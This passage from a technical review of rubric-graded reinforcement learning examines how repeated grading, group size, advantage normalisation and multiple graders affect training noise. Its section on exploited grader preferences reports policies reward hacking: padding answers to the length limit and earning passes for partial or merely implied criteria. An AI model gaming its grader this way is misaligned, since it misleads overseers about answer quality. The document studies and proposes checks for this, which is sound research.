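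They tested it on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, using two small graders and four qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Each grader had rated every answer 30 times on each quality, and the simulation drew from those stored ratings. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for equal allocation. Equal allocation's error was still 0.291 after 100,000 queries.

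Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many queries as equal allocation. This holds in four of the eight combinations of grader and quality. In the other four, the method's error after 50,000 queries was 6% to 22% higher than that of equal allocation after 100,000.

The method is also designed for far more grading than is practical in a training run. Its initial phase took 20,164 queries, or about 20 per answer, and the full budgets allowed 50 to 100 per answer. When the researchers shortened the initial phase to about 11 queries per answer, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 queries it was almost the same as with equal allocation. A training run that grades each rollout five times would finish grading before the method began to adapt.

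Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several graders with different prices. If a grader charges c per pass and has noise variance σ² on an answer, the share of the budget that should go to that answer is proportional to

(cσ²)^(p/(p + 2))

where p sets how heavily large errors count. With equal prices, p = 2 minimises the total squared error and divides passes by standard deviation. As p grows without limit, only the worst error matters and the passes follow the variance.

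They also prove that each answer needs only one grader, the one with the lowest price multiplied by variance. A grader at half the price is therefore the better choice as long as its variance is less than twice as high. The same product appears in the formula for training. At the best repeat count, the variance multiplied by the budget is

(√(Sa) + √(Nb))²

so if K* is above 1 and two graders measure the same contrast, the better one has the lower N × b. Both results assume that the graders agree on average. A cheap grader that consistently favours certain answers would look good by this measure and still teach the policy the wrong thing.

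Neither allocation rule directly optimises the policy. The worst error matters if each answer needs an accurate score, but an update averages over many rollouts, so a few bad scores matter less. Total error is more relevant to training, though a reward error distorts the update more when the rollout has a large gradient. Cochran (1977) proves in *Sampling Techniques* that, for a weighted average, the number of measurements in each group should be proportional to the group's weight times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost of one measurement. For a training update with a fixed baseline, the number of grading passes for each rollout should therefore be proportional to its gradient size times its grading noise.

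If gradient sizes are similar, rollout i should get

Kᵢ = √(σᵢ²a / (Sb))

passes, which is the original formula with the rollout's own noise in place of the average. Return to the case where four passes were best, and suppose that half of the rollouts have a noise variance of 0.1 and half have 1.5. Grading the easy half once and the hard half five times uses three passes on average instead of four, and lowers the variance at fixed cost by a further 12.5%. That is a modest gain, and it assumes that the team already knows which rollouts are hard to grade.

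Other methods vary the number of rollouts per prompt instead. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives the same rule, giving each prompt rollouts in proportion to the standard deviation of its gradient. In practice it replaces that standard deviation with p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's past success rate. Nguyen and colleagues also predict success rates and give more rollouts to prompts with uncertain outcomes.

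If the rubric grader is noisy, these methods might spend extra rollouts on prompts that provide no learning signal, because one grading pass cannot distinguish grader noise from real differences between rollouts.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

No published training run appears to vary both the repeat count and the group size while keeping total compute equal. In *RAR²*, more grading passes meant a larger budget. Cheng and colleagues kept the budget equal but used exact rewards. Two other studies, one by Saha and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues, divided a fixed grading budget among fixed answers and did not train a policy.

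*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested group sizes from 8 to 128 rollouts per prompt with a rubric grader. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 by 32 rollouts and then barely changed. The larger groups also used more compute, so the comparison was not at a fixed budget. According to the paper, the grader's capacity limited how many rollouts were practical. A second grading pass would therefore have competed directly with a larger group.

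The formula gives predictions that a proper comparison could test. With a cost ratio of 2.5, the budget for 16 rollouts with five passes each also pays for about 22 rollouts with three passes, 27 with two, or 34 with one. Leaving out variation between prompts, the predicted gradient variance relative to one pass is:

| Plan | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 rollouts, one pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
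| 27 rollouts, two passes | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| 22 rollouts, three passes | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 16 rollouts, five passes | 0.77 | 1.29 | 1.80 |

At a reliability of 0.5, one, two and three grading passes give such similar results that variation between training runs would probably hide the effect of the number of passes. A test would need a grader that is clearly noisy or clearly reliable, and researchers would need to measure the reliability of its total score within groups before choosing which plans to compare.

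They would also need to adjust the learning rate, because the plans put different numbers of rollouts into each update. Cheng and colleagues found that scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better than keeping it constant or scaling it linearly. By that rule, the plan with 34 rollouts per prompt should have a learning rate about 46% higher than the plan with 16. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes that, as far as its authors know, earlier comparisons of prompt-selection methods neither varied the balance between prompts and rollouts nor tuned the learning rate for each configuration. If every plan used the same learning rate, differences in their results could reflect how well that rate suited each plan rather than the effect of repeated grading.

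## Which grading errors repetition can remove

The formula for the best repeat count assumes that each grading pass makes fresh mistakes. Graders also make mistakes that recur on every pass. What extra passes or extra rollouts do about a mistake depends on which rollouts it affects, as four cases from the burn rubric show:

| Error | Example | More passes | More rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading noise | The grader passes "run the tap over it for a bit" on one reading and fails it on the next | Reduce it | Average it out |
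| Persistent error on one rollout | One answer says "let the kitchen sink do the work for twenty minutes", and the grader fails it on cooling every time | No effect | Average it out |
| Shift common to the group | The rubric asks for paracetamol, every answer recommends acetaminophen (the same drug), and the grader fails them all | Not needed, because it cancels | Not needed, because it cancels |
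| Consistent preference | The grader passes long answers that mention doctors but never explain when to see one | No effect | No effect |

A simple model of the score that rollout i receives on pass k includes all four:

sᵢₖ = tᵢ + c + βxᵢ + pᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here tᵢ is the rollout's true quality, c is the shift common to the group, xᵢ is a feature such as length, β is how strongly the grader favours that feature, pᵢ is the rollout's own persistent error, and eᵢₖ is regrading noise. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes c. If pᵢ has variance P and eᵢₖ has variance N, averaging K passes over n rollouts leaves an error variance proportional to

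(P + N/K) / n

Extra grading passes reduce only the noise term, while extra rollouts reduce both terms. The preference βxᵢ appears in neither term because it changes the average direction of the update. More passes and more rollouts only make the update follow that preference more reliably.

Regrading cannot separate true quality from persistent error, so both count as contrast. Suppose that a single pass has a measured reliability of 0.2 and that half of the contrast is persistent error. Five passes raise the measured reliability to 0.56, but true quality then accounts for only 28% of the variance in scores, and no number of passes can raise that share above 50%. High measured reliability therefore doesn't show that a grader's scores mostly reflect true quality. The formula for the best repeat count still works, because each new rollout brings a new persistent error along with new content.

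A grading error cancels only if it shifts every rollout's score by the same amount. If half of the answers had left out the painkiller, failing every answer would have erased a real difference between them.

### Four patterns of error at the same rate

In the Python experiments that varied the error rate, Plesner and colleagues also tested how much the pattern of errors matters at a fixed rate. The policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs for each problem. Running three unit tests on each program gave a grid of 48 results, and the researchers flipped an average of 10% of them in one of four ways.

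| What flips together | Training runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact rewards) | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for all 16 programs | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All three results for one program | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each result independently | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered the best score by less than one point, while errors that affected programs separately lowered it by about four. The exact gaps are uncertain because three of the patterns had only two runs. A second policy, GLM4 9B, showed the same split. Its best scores were 0.891 and 0.900 for the group-level patterns and 0.866 and 0.875 for the others, although most of these results come from one run. For that policy, flipping whole programs was slightly more harmful than flipping single results, so it is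 unclear which of those two patterns is worse.

Group-level flips that reverse every result also reverse the advantages, so they are not harmless shifts. Flipping a single test shifts all rewards equally only when all 16 programs pass it or all 16 fail it. This happens more often as the policy improves, which may explain why these errors did so little damage. When all 16 programs are correct, a group-level flip still gives them equal rewards, so their advantages are zero. Separate flips give equally correct programs different rewards, and the policy then learns from a ranking that is pure noise. At a 10% rate, at least one whole-program flip occurs in 81% of such groups, and at least one single-result flip in over 99%.

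The separate flips could represent either regrading noise or persistent errors on single rollouts. The experiment graded each program once and used new programs for the next update, so there is no way to distinguish the two from its results. The difference matters only to a team considering a second grading pass, which would reduce the damage from regrading noise but not from persistent errors.

Unit tests resemble rubric criteria in that every rollout in the group gets several pass-or-fail checks, and the reward is their average. But these problems had three tests each, whereas rubrics often have ten or more criteria with different weights. Criteria can also be vague or half met, while a test has one correct result. The most important difference is that the artificial flips did not depend on the program's content. A language model's grading errors depend on the answer's wording, so a policy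 can learn which wordings earn an undeserved pass.

Plesner and colleagues' two model graders, which predicted test results from the code, had errors of this kind. The policy trained with the smaller grader reached a best score of only 0.704, compared with 0.817 when 40% of groups were reversed at random, so the smaller grader did more damage than that much random error. It recognised over 90% of true passes but also passed many failures. Both graders ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so grading again would mostly have repeated the same mistakes.

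The researchers measured each grader's accuracy on answers from the policy it had trained. When a policy writes fewer correct programs, its grader has more chances to pass a wrong one, so some of the smaller grader's apparent inaccuracy may be a result of the poor training as well as a cause of it.

### Steady verdicts can be wrong

Setting the grader's temperature to 0 can make verdicts steadier without repeated grading, because the model then always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding). *RAR²* reports that greedy decoding made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with human experts by more than 15% on both health and professional questions, compared with sampled verdicts at high reasoning effort. Some of that drop may come from differences in reasoning, since agreement also rose with reasoning effort.

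Greedy decoding can turn regrading noise into persistent error. Suppose a correct answer passes a criterion on 40% of readings and a wrong answer passes on 10%. Averaging many sampled verdicts ranks them correctly. A grader that always gave its most common verdict would fail both, and a reliability check would find no noise even though the grades no longer distinguished the two answers.

Comparisons between graders also show that consistency between passes is a poor guide to accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' tests on finance and law answers, GPT-6 Astra's totals varied less between passes than Claude Opus 5's. Yet without the reliability filter, Astra's verdicts matched the experts' on 81.6% of items and Opus's on 82.9%. Since Astra's totals barely changed between passes, most of its disagreements with the experts were probably persistent. Its false passes and false fails were almost equally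 common, at about 9% of items each, but the errors could still have favoured answers with a particular feature.

The same limit applies to the filter in *RAR²*, which keeps criteria that the grader judges consistently. Yin and colleagues note that their reliability formula measures reproducibility, not correctness, so they also compared verdicts with expert labels.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that experiments with random flips make training look more robust than it is. In mathematics, a fixed program usually checks answers against a key. If the key is wrong for a question, correct answers to that question fail every time. Random flips change from one draw to the next, so they partly cancel.

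Their main target was an earlier finding that a model trained entirely on incorrect answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. They then cleaned the dataset:

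1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly incorrect answer with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the symbolic checker had missed.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised the instructions to GPT-5 until they found no errors in a fresh sample.

This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions with wrong keys. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on these questions scored 8.5% to 10.0% lower on three sets of mathematics problems than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. With half of the keys wrong, policies trained with five methods intended to make learning more stable or robust still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below one trained with ordinary GRPO on correct keys.

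The wrong keys were answers from the same base model, so they rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones. Such keys consistently favor particular wrong answers, which may do more harm than errors from an unrelated source.

To test how human mistakes affect training, Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them (62%). Five models scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

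The conflict with random-flip experiments is smaller at low error rates. With 10% of the keys wrong, the loss in mathematics was only 1.5%. The study's large losses come from datasets in which most or all of the keys were wrong, and few teams would knowingly use a rubric grader with such a high error rate.

These errors are also in the answer key, which the checker applies as written. The rubric equivalent is a faulty criterion, such as one that gives credit for putting butter on a burn. Even a perfect grader would apply it on every pass, so only correcting the rubric would help. Zhu and Kang did not test open-ended answers or graders whose verdicts change between readings. For rubric training, their objection applies to the errors that stay the same from pass to pass, and random flips remain a reasonable model of the rest.

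### Whether a second grader helps

If one grader repeats its mistakes, a different grader might catch them. How much that helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. For k equally accurate graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent graders that would provide as much information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A single grader's persistent errors have a ρ of 1, so any number of passes is equivalent to one. Using different graders helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that had each been answered by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent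 to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and also finds higher correlations between models from the same developer. Replacing two weak graders with two strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

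With a correlation of 0.39, averaging two equally accurate graders would leave 70% of the persistent error variance, while grading twice with one grader would leave all of it. Adding a second grader is therefore a better use of compute for reducing persistent errors, if it is about as accurate as the first. If it is less accurate, the combined verdicts can be worse than the better grader's alone. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single model was right on 84.2% of items and the majority vote of nine on 77.7%.

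These correlations come mostly from tasks other than rubric grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often rubric graders make the same errors, using 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. It compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. With a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

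Other models are probably most likely to repeat the errors a classifier is most confident about, so the overlap across all errors may be smaller. Some of this overlap may also be harmless in training. Most of the criteria used graded levels, and on six of the seven sets with such levels, Jev and all three language models rated answers lower on average than the human raters did. If a grader is equally strict with every rollout, the difference cancels within a group. But using Jev's confidence to decide which verdicts to pass on to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when the researchers used the human labels to choose the cut-offs.

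The training results of Liu and colleagues also suggest this, since plain averaging of two graders did not beat the better grader alone. They did better with a method called RaRE, which drops the most disputed rollouts, as described earlier, and gives more weight to the more confident grader.

The confidence comes from the probabilities that each grader assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. If those probabilities have mean E and variance Var, the grader's rating is E and its weight is

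1 / (1 + Var)

Suppose one grader puts all its probability on a 4 and the other puts half on 1 and half on 5. The first has a weight of 1. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average of the two means.

| Reward, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Health score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
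| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.295 |
| Both, weighted and dropped | 0.364 |

Neither change helped this pair by itself, but with both changes the pair scored 2.5 points above the best single grader. The 95% intervals of the combined method and the single graders do not overlap, although they reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers, but RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family regraded them. On science questions, its lead over the best single grader was 0.6 points and not significant.

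Other confidence weights performed poorly. With weighting by the probability of the most likely rating, the trained policy scored 0.214 on a subset of the health questions, below the untrained policy's 0.266. Adding a second grader can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the team combines the ratings. RaRE cannot remove errors that both graders make, and Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed rollouts could discard cases in which only one grader noticed a safety problem.

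Even with one grader, reading the rating probabilities in a single call removes the noise that repeats would average away, because the mean E is the average rating the grader would give over many samples. This works only when the grader gives the rating straight after the input. If it reasons first, much of the randomness lies in the reasoning, and the final probabilities reflect only one line of thought.

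### Preferences that training exploits

A consistent preference does the most damage because the policy changes in response to it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that three frontier models all judged unsatisfied.

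| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The rising share alone does not prove exploitation, because once real improvement slows, random false passes make up more of the new passes even if their rate stays the same. But random errors at a constant rate would not raise the average grade. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the training reward kept rising while the reward from the three frontier models levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy's score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, and the three frontier models may have missed errors they shared with the training grader.

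GPT-4o-mini was too lenient from the start of training. On the untrained policy's science answers, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%, judged against the majority of the reference models. gpt-oss-120b wrongly passed 5.5% and wrongly failed 2.4%. Averaging repeated grades from GPT-4o-mini would make its leniency more consistent but wouldn't correct it, so the money for the extra grading might be better spent on the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

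Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these false passes into three groups. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as recommending running water but not the required 20 minutes of it. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false passes as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions. A second grading model would therefore tend to be lenient in the same ways. Splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what counts as a pass might remove more of these errors.

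A grader's preference for length is the easiest to see in the policy's output. On a set of 1,000 health questions, Liu and colleagues' untrained policy wrote 1,610 characters on average, and 4.2% of its answers reached the limit of about 4,000 characters. After training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the average was 3,869 characters, and with gpt-oss-120b, 97% of answers reached the limit. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run cut the average to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. The extra text had earned reward in training without improving the answers, and the penalty removed most of it without additional grading.

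More rollouts can even help the policy find such a preference. If 1% of answers contain a feature that the grader overrates, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one such answer, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a rubric grader and examines how easily a policy discovers and exploits each one. In ordinary training nobody knows the biases in advance, so a team needs an outside check. *Rubric Dropout* regrades the policy's answers every 20 updates with a stronger model from another family and tracks the share of criteria that the training grader passes and the stronger model rejects.

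Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. When the three frontier models graded with the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content.

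## What group normalisation does with leftover grading noise

Averaging several grading passes always makes a reward less noisy, but it does not always make the update less noisy, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When those rewards differ only because of grading noise, the division cancels the benefit of averaging. The formula for the best repeat count left out this division.

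### Every group gets the same total

With the formula in the first section, the squared advantages in a group add up to G unless all the rewards are equal. This total doesn't depend on how wide the gaps between rewards are, or on whether they come from real differences or grading noise. In the burn example, it is 4 both before and after the grader changed its verdict on rollout C. Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gets a total of G − 1 instead.

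*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that zoom into large images, gives an extreme case. If twelve rollouts are all correct and one of them is penalised for an extra zoom, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

Grading noise can have the same effect as the zoom cost. Suppose all the rollouts for a prompt are equally good, and a single grading pass adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging four passes halves the noise to 0.05. The group's standard deviation also halves, so dividing by it makes the advantages as large as they were with one pass. Even averaging a hundred passes would only change which rollouts score higher by chance, not the size of the advantages.

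More grading passes do help when the rollouts really differ. Contrast then accounts for a share of the squared advantages roughly equal to the reliability. In a group of 16 with a single-pass reliability of 0.2, the squared advantages total 16, and contrast contributes about 3.2 of that with one pass and 8.9 with five. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* measures the effect as the chance that a rollout one standard deviation from the group mean gets an advantage with the right sign. For a large group with the same single-pass reliability, that chance is 69% with one pass and 87% with five if errors are independent and normally distributed.

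### A lower best repeat count

If every prompt had the same contrast and the same noise, the division would rescale the whole update by one factor. A different learning rate could offset that, and the best repeat count would stay the same. The calculation of the best repeat count changes when some prompts have contrast and others have none.

Let f be the share of prompts without contrast, and let S be the contrast in the rest. A reasonable aim is to maximise the squared size of the expected update relative to its variance. For large groups, and leaving out variation between prompts, the best repeat counts are

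without division: K* = √(Na / ((1 − f)Sb))

with division: K* = √(Na / (Sb))

If half of the prompts have no contrast in the earlier case, with a reliability of 0.2 and a cost ratio of 4, six passes are best without division, and going from one pass to four at the same total cost improves the ratio by 88%. With division, four passes are best and the improvement is 56%. The improvement is smaller because, with division, extra passes no longer reduce the noise in groups without contrast.

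### Averages, votes and ties

A group of equally good rollouts does no harm if all its rewards tie, because every advantage is then zero. How often they tie depends on how the team combines the grading passes. As a calculated example rather than a training result, suppose that eight rollouts all meet a single criterion and that each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Reward | Groups with a spurious update | Average squared advantage, with division | Average squared advantage, without division |
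|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 57% | 0.57 | 0.079 |
| Majority of three | 20% | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Mean of three | 92% | 0.92 | 0.026 |
| Majority of five | 7% | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Mean of five | 98.5% | 0.985 | 0.016 |

Single verdicts tie when all eight are correct, which happens 43% of the time. A majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so its results tie much more often. The mean of three almost never ties unless all 24 verdicts are correct. One wrong verdict leaves one rollout with 0.67 and seven with 1, and normalisation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Averaging three passes therefore cuts the noise in the rewards to a third but raises the noise in the advantages by more than 60%.

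Voting works this well only with an accurate grader and very few criteria. At a 30% error rate, 86% of groups still get a spurious update after a vote of three, compared with 94% after a single verdict.

Longer rubrics make ties rare because each criterion is another chance for a grading error to change a rollout's total. With ten equally weighted criteria, all met by all eight rollouts, and a 10% error rate, grading each criterion once produces a spurious update in more than 99.9% of groups. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each criterion still produces one in 90% of groups. Unequal weights make ties rarer still, since two rollouts marked as failing different criteria no longer get the same total. With an ordinary rubric, a group of equally good rollouts will nearly always produce a full-sized update.

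### A floor under the noise

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower limit on the noise in a normalised update. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as puzzles and web shopping, where randomness can come from the environment as well as from sampling. For one prompt with G rollouts, the variance of the gradient is at least

(1/G) × (σ²/RV) × E‖s‖²

Here σ² is the variance of the reward noise, RV is the total variance of the prompt's rewards, and ‖s‖² is the squared length of the direction that makes a rollout more probable. The proof assumes that rollouts are independent and that the noise has zero mean and the same variance for every rollout. It also uses the exact mean and standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, whereas GRPO estimates both from the group.

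The paper describes this floor as growing in proportion to 1/RV, but the growth is limited as the rewards draw together because RV includes the noise. The ratio σ²/RV is one minus the reliability, so it cannot exceed 1. It is 0.2 for a reliability of 0.8, and 1 for a group without contrast. With K passes the ratio becomes (N/K)/(S + N/K). More passes lower it unless S is zero, in which case it stays at 1.

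In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit for pass-or-fail rewards. Wrong verdicts keep the standard deviation from approaching zero, so dividing by it cannot magnify small differences indefinitely. The same effect weakens the reward for a rare success, as the earlier figures for flipped verdicts showed.

They also prove that if training includes a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, flipped verdicts lower the final accuracy. The weakened advantages balance the penalty at a lower accuracy, so longer training would not make up for the noise. Correcting for estimated flip rates raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points. This correction can restore the average size of the signal without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

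### Averaging rewards or averaging advantages

The best test of how averaging and division interact used recommendations rather than rubrics. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer Reddit users' requests for film recommendations. Several people had often replied to the same request. The standard method picks one reply at random and rewards the model for each film it lists that also appears in that reply. The choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging the reward over several replies reduces this noise, much as averaging grading passes reduces regrading noise.

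The researchers compared two ways of scaling a 2-billion-parameter model's advantages, dividing them either by the group's standard deviation or by the same constant for every group. The scores below are recall on validation requests, which is the percentage of the titles people named that appeared in the model's top 20.

| Replies averaged | One | Two | Four | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every group | 23.52 | 24.00 | 24.67 | 24.86 |
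| Group's own standard deviation | 24.00 | 24.26 | 24.65 | 23.68 |

With a constant scale, recall rose by 1.3 points as the noise fell. With group scaling, it rose until four replies and then dropped below its starting point. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging many replies allows very small gaps between rewards, which group scaling then inflates. In their worst case, one person's vote out of n counts n times as much as it should. Similarly, when K verdicts are averaged, one dissenting verdict can count K times as much as it should.

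They also reversed the two steps, computing a separate set of advantages for each reply and then averaging the advantages. On test requests, this scored 0.93 points above the standard method over three runs. Averaging the rewards first, over the same replies, scored 0.04 to 0.22 points below the standard method.

A team that already runs several grading passes could do the same without extra grades by normalising each pass separately and averaging the results. In the example with eight equally good rollouts, this would reduce the average squared advantage with three passes from 0.92 to 0.19, because chance differences in the scores partly cancel across passes. The experiment used human replies, though, and disagreement about films added much more noise than a good grader's inconsistency would.

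### Skipping groups with little variation

A team can also leave suspect groups out of the update. Wang and colleagues rank the groups in each update by reward variance and keep just enough of the top ones to account for a set share of the total, usually 90%. With GRPO, this raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%. It also shortened each update by 26% to 41% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

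Filtering still requires generating and grading the rollouts it discards. It also works only if some groups vary much more than others. On FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ground, the variances were fairly similar across groups, and filtering lowered GRPO's success rate by 3.0 points in the main comparison and 5.0 in another.

With a noisy grader, the bigger problem is that reward variance includes the noise. When Wang and colleagues made 80% to 100% of the moves in FrozenLake random, filtering no longer had an advantage. If a rubric's single-pass reliability is 0.2, a group whose rollouts really differ in quality might have a reward variance of 1.0, and a group whose rollouts don't might have 0.8. Sixteen rollouts are too few to tell these groups apart. Averaging four grading passes would reduce the variances to 0.4 and 0.2. Repeated grading can therefore help indirectly, by making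 it easier to identify which groups to skip.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards only groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts to replace them, so it doesn't remove spurious differences. In the single-verdict example, it would discard the 43% of groups that the grader got right and keep the 57% with errors. Li and colleagues tried this kind of filtering on their recommender. Updates took 16.3 seconds instead of 5.65, and the gain of 0.23 points was not significant.

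The filter in *RAR²* separates noise from contrast, but it always keeps at least one positively weighted criterion, so it would probably leave a group without contrast unchanged.

### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Small score differences caused by grading noise therefore stay small, and averaging K grading passes divides their variance by K, even in groups whose rollouts all deserve the same score.

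*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model that gives each answer a continuous score. Without the division, the policy's win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. The change had little effect with exact pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when scores are close together. However, a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the errors in this test were probably persistent.

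The main drawback of removing the division by the group's standard deviation is less progress on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick show that with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, a prompt's influence on the update is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and p(1−p) without it, where p is the success rate. A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time therefore has 44% of the influence of one it solves half the time under GRPO, which keeps the division, but only 19% under Dr. GRPO, which removes it. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

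When the grader flips 10% of verdicts, the influence of the 5% prompt under GRPO falls from 44% to 27%, so leaving out the division sacrifices much less than it would with exact rewards.

The loss can still be large on some tasks. In Wang and colleagues' unfiltered runs, Dr. GRPO reached 23.2% on FrozenLake and GRPO reached 70.9%, but the two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO also changes how answer length affects the update, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

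### Scaling by the whole batch

Batch scaling subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. As *ViRA* points out, this preserves the ratio between any two advantages in the batch. A group whose rewards are close together therefore gets a small update, as in Dr. GRPO, while the overall update size adjusts as rewards change during training.

Hard prompts lose influence here too, and prompts with widely spread rewards gain it. The spread depends partly on the number of criteria in the rubric. One wrong verdict moves the reward by a third on a rubric with three equal criteria, but by only a thirtieth on one with thirty. Short rubrics could therefore dominate the update because their rewards are noisier. Group scaling prevents this by giving every group the same total weight.

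Li and colleagues' results do not clearly favour group scaling or batch scaling. When they sampled all requests equally often, group scaling scored higher with the 2-billion-parameter model, by 0.58 points for the averaged reward and 0.69 for a reward that accepted a title from any reply. For the second reward, the difference was 0.09 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and −0.01 with a 9-billion-parameter one. Group scaling had cancelled the benefit of averaging when they sampled requests in proportion to their number of replies. That sampling included more requests with many replies, where averaging produces the smallest gaps between rewards and group scaling can inflate them most.

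## Whether larger groups make up for a noisy grader

Some grading noise reaches the update however a team scales its advantages. A larger group averages over more of this noise, so a team with a poor grader might be able to train as good a policy as it would with a better one by sampling more rollouts. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether extra training can make up for a poor grader, even in principle.

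### Slower learning or a lower end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, conclude that noise from a grader that is better than chance changes how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. They study pass-or-fail rewards with separate rates for false passes (FPR) and false fails (FNR), and combine the two in Youden's index:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

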